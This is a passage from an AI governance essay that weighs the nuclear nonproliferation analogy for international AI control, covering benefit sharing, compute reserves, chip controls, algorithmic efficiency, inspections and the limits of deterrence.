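An offer's appeal and risks depend heavily on what the group shares. Claire Dennis and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, distinguished between sharing the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and the money AI earns. Chips would appeal most to a government that wants independence, but it could also use them to train a dangerous model. Money would not directly give the government that ability, although it could spend the money on chips. Access falls between the two, because the supplier can watch for misuse but can also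 cut the government off.

To make access to reactor fuel more dependable, the IAEA keeps a reserve in Kazakhstan. A country can buy from it if politics interrupts its normal supply and it meets the agency's inspection requirements. The reserve gives governments less reason to build enrichment plants, which can also make bomb material. An international reserve of computing power could work similarly for AI if an independent body controlled it and customers could keep ordinary business data private.

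*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a partnership between governments and companies to widen access to advanced AI. The 1946 plans for international control of nuclear technology were more ambitious. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Emery-Xu and colleagues revived the Acheson-Lilienthal idea, but researchers have mostly drawn cautionary lessons from the failure of the Baruch Plan.

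### Where the comparison fails

The IAEA counts about 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. Producing plutonium takes a reactor and a plant for separating it from spent fuel, both of which inspectors have some chance of finding. A trained AI model, by contrast, is software, so anyone who steals the weights can make as many copies as they like. A rival may also learn from a model through distillation without obtaining the weights.

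Advanced chips are a better parallel because few factories can make them. But they are useful for almost everything computers do, and companies already own millions of them. A power station can run on uranium that is too weakly enriched for a bomb, but a chip that helps a hospital read scans can later help train a dangerous AI. Chips that report their location or limit how customers connect them could partly separate harmless uses from dangerous ones, if their owners could not disable the controls.

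Better algorithms will also make any limit on chips weaker over time. Suppose a dangerous AI takes 32,000 chips to train today, and researchers halve that number every year. Five years later, it would take 1,000. Inspectors would have to find ever smaller data centres, while the amount of plutonium that nuclear inspectors look for has hardly changed in decades.

Keeping the algorithms secret might slow this down, but Toby Ord doubts it would do so for long. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, he argues that key ideas would leak even under security as strict as that at Los Alamos, where the United States designed its first bombs, and that rival teams would stay close behind. He therefore rejects plans to leave safety work until just before powerful AI arrives.

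The treaty also relied on inspections of how countries used nuclear material, and on threats from powerful governments against countries that seemed likely to break the rules. In the 1970s, the United States pressed Taiwan and South Korea, which both depended on its protection, to abandon their weapons programmes. These measures did not always work. Iraq belonged to the treaty while it secretly worked on a bomb, and inspectors uncovered the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran, another member. No agency has a comparable right to inspect AI data centres, and neither the United States nor China depends on the other for its defence.

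A nuclear hold-out is also easier to tolerate than a careless AI developer. India and Pakistan can deter each other because their leaders control the weapons and want to survive, but deterrence would not prevent an accident with an AI that its developer had failed to control.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* uses historical precedents more narrowly, as evidence that governments can put such arrangements into practice. It does not treat them as evidence that the arrangements will work, and it gives separate reasons specific to AI for expecting its plan to succeed. The nuclear record supports that caution. Governments inspected one another's reactors during the Cold War, so inspecting data centres may be possible too, but the inspectors would still need to know which computations were dangerous.
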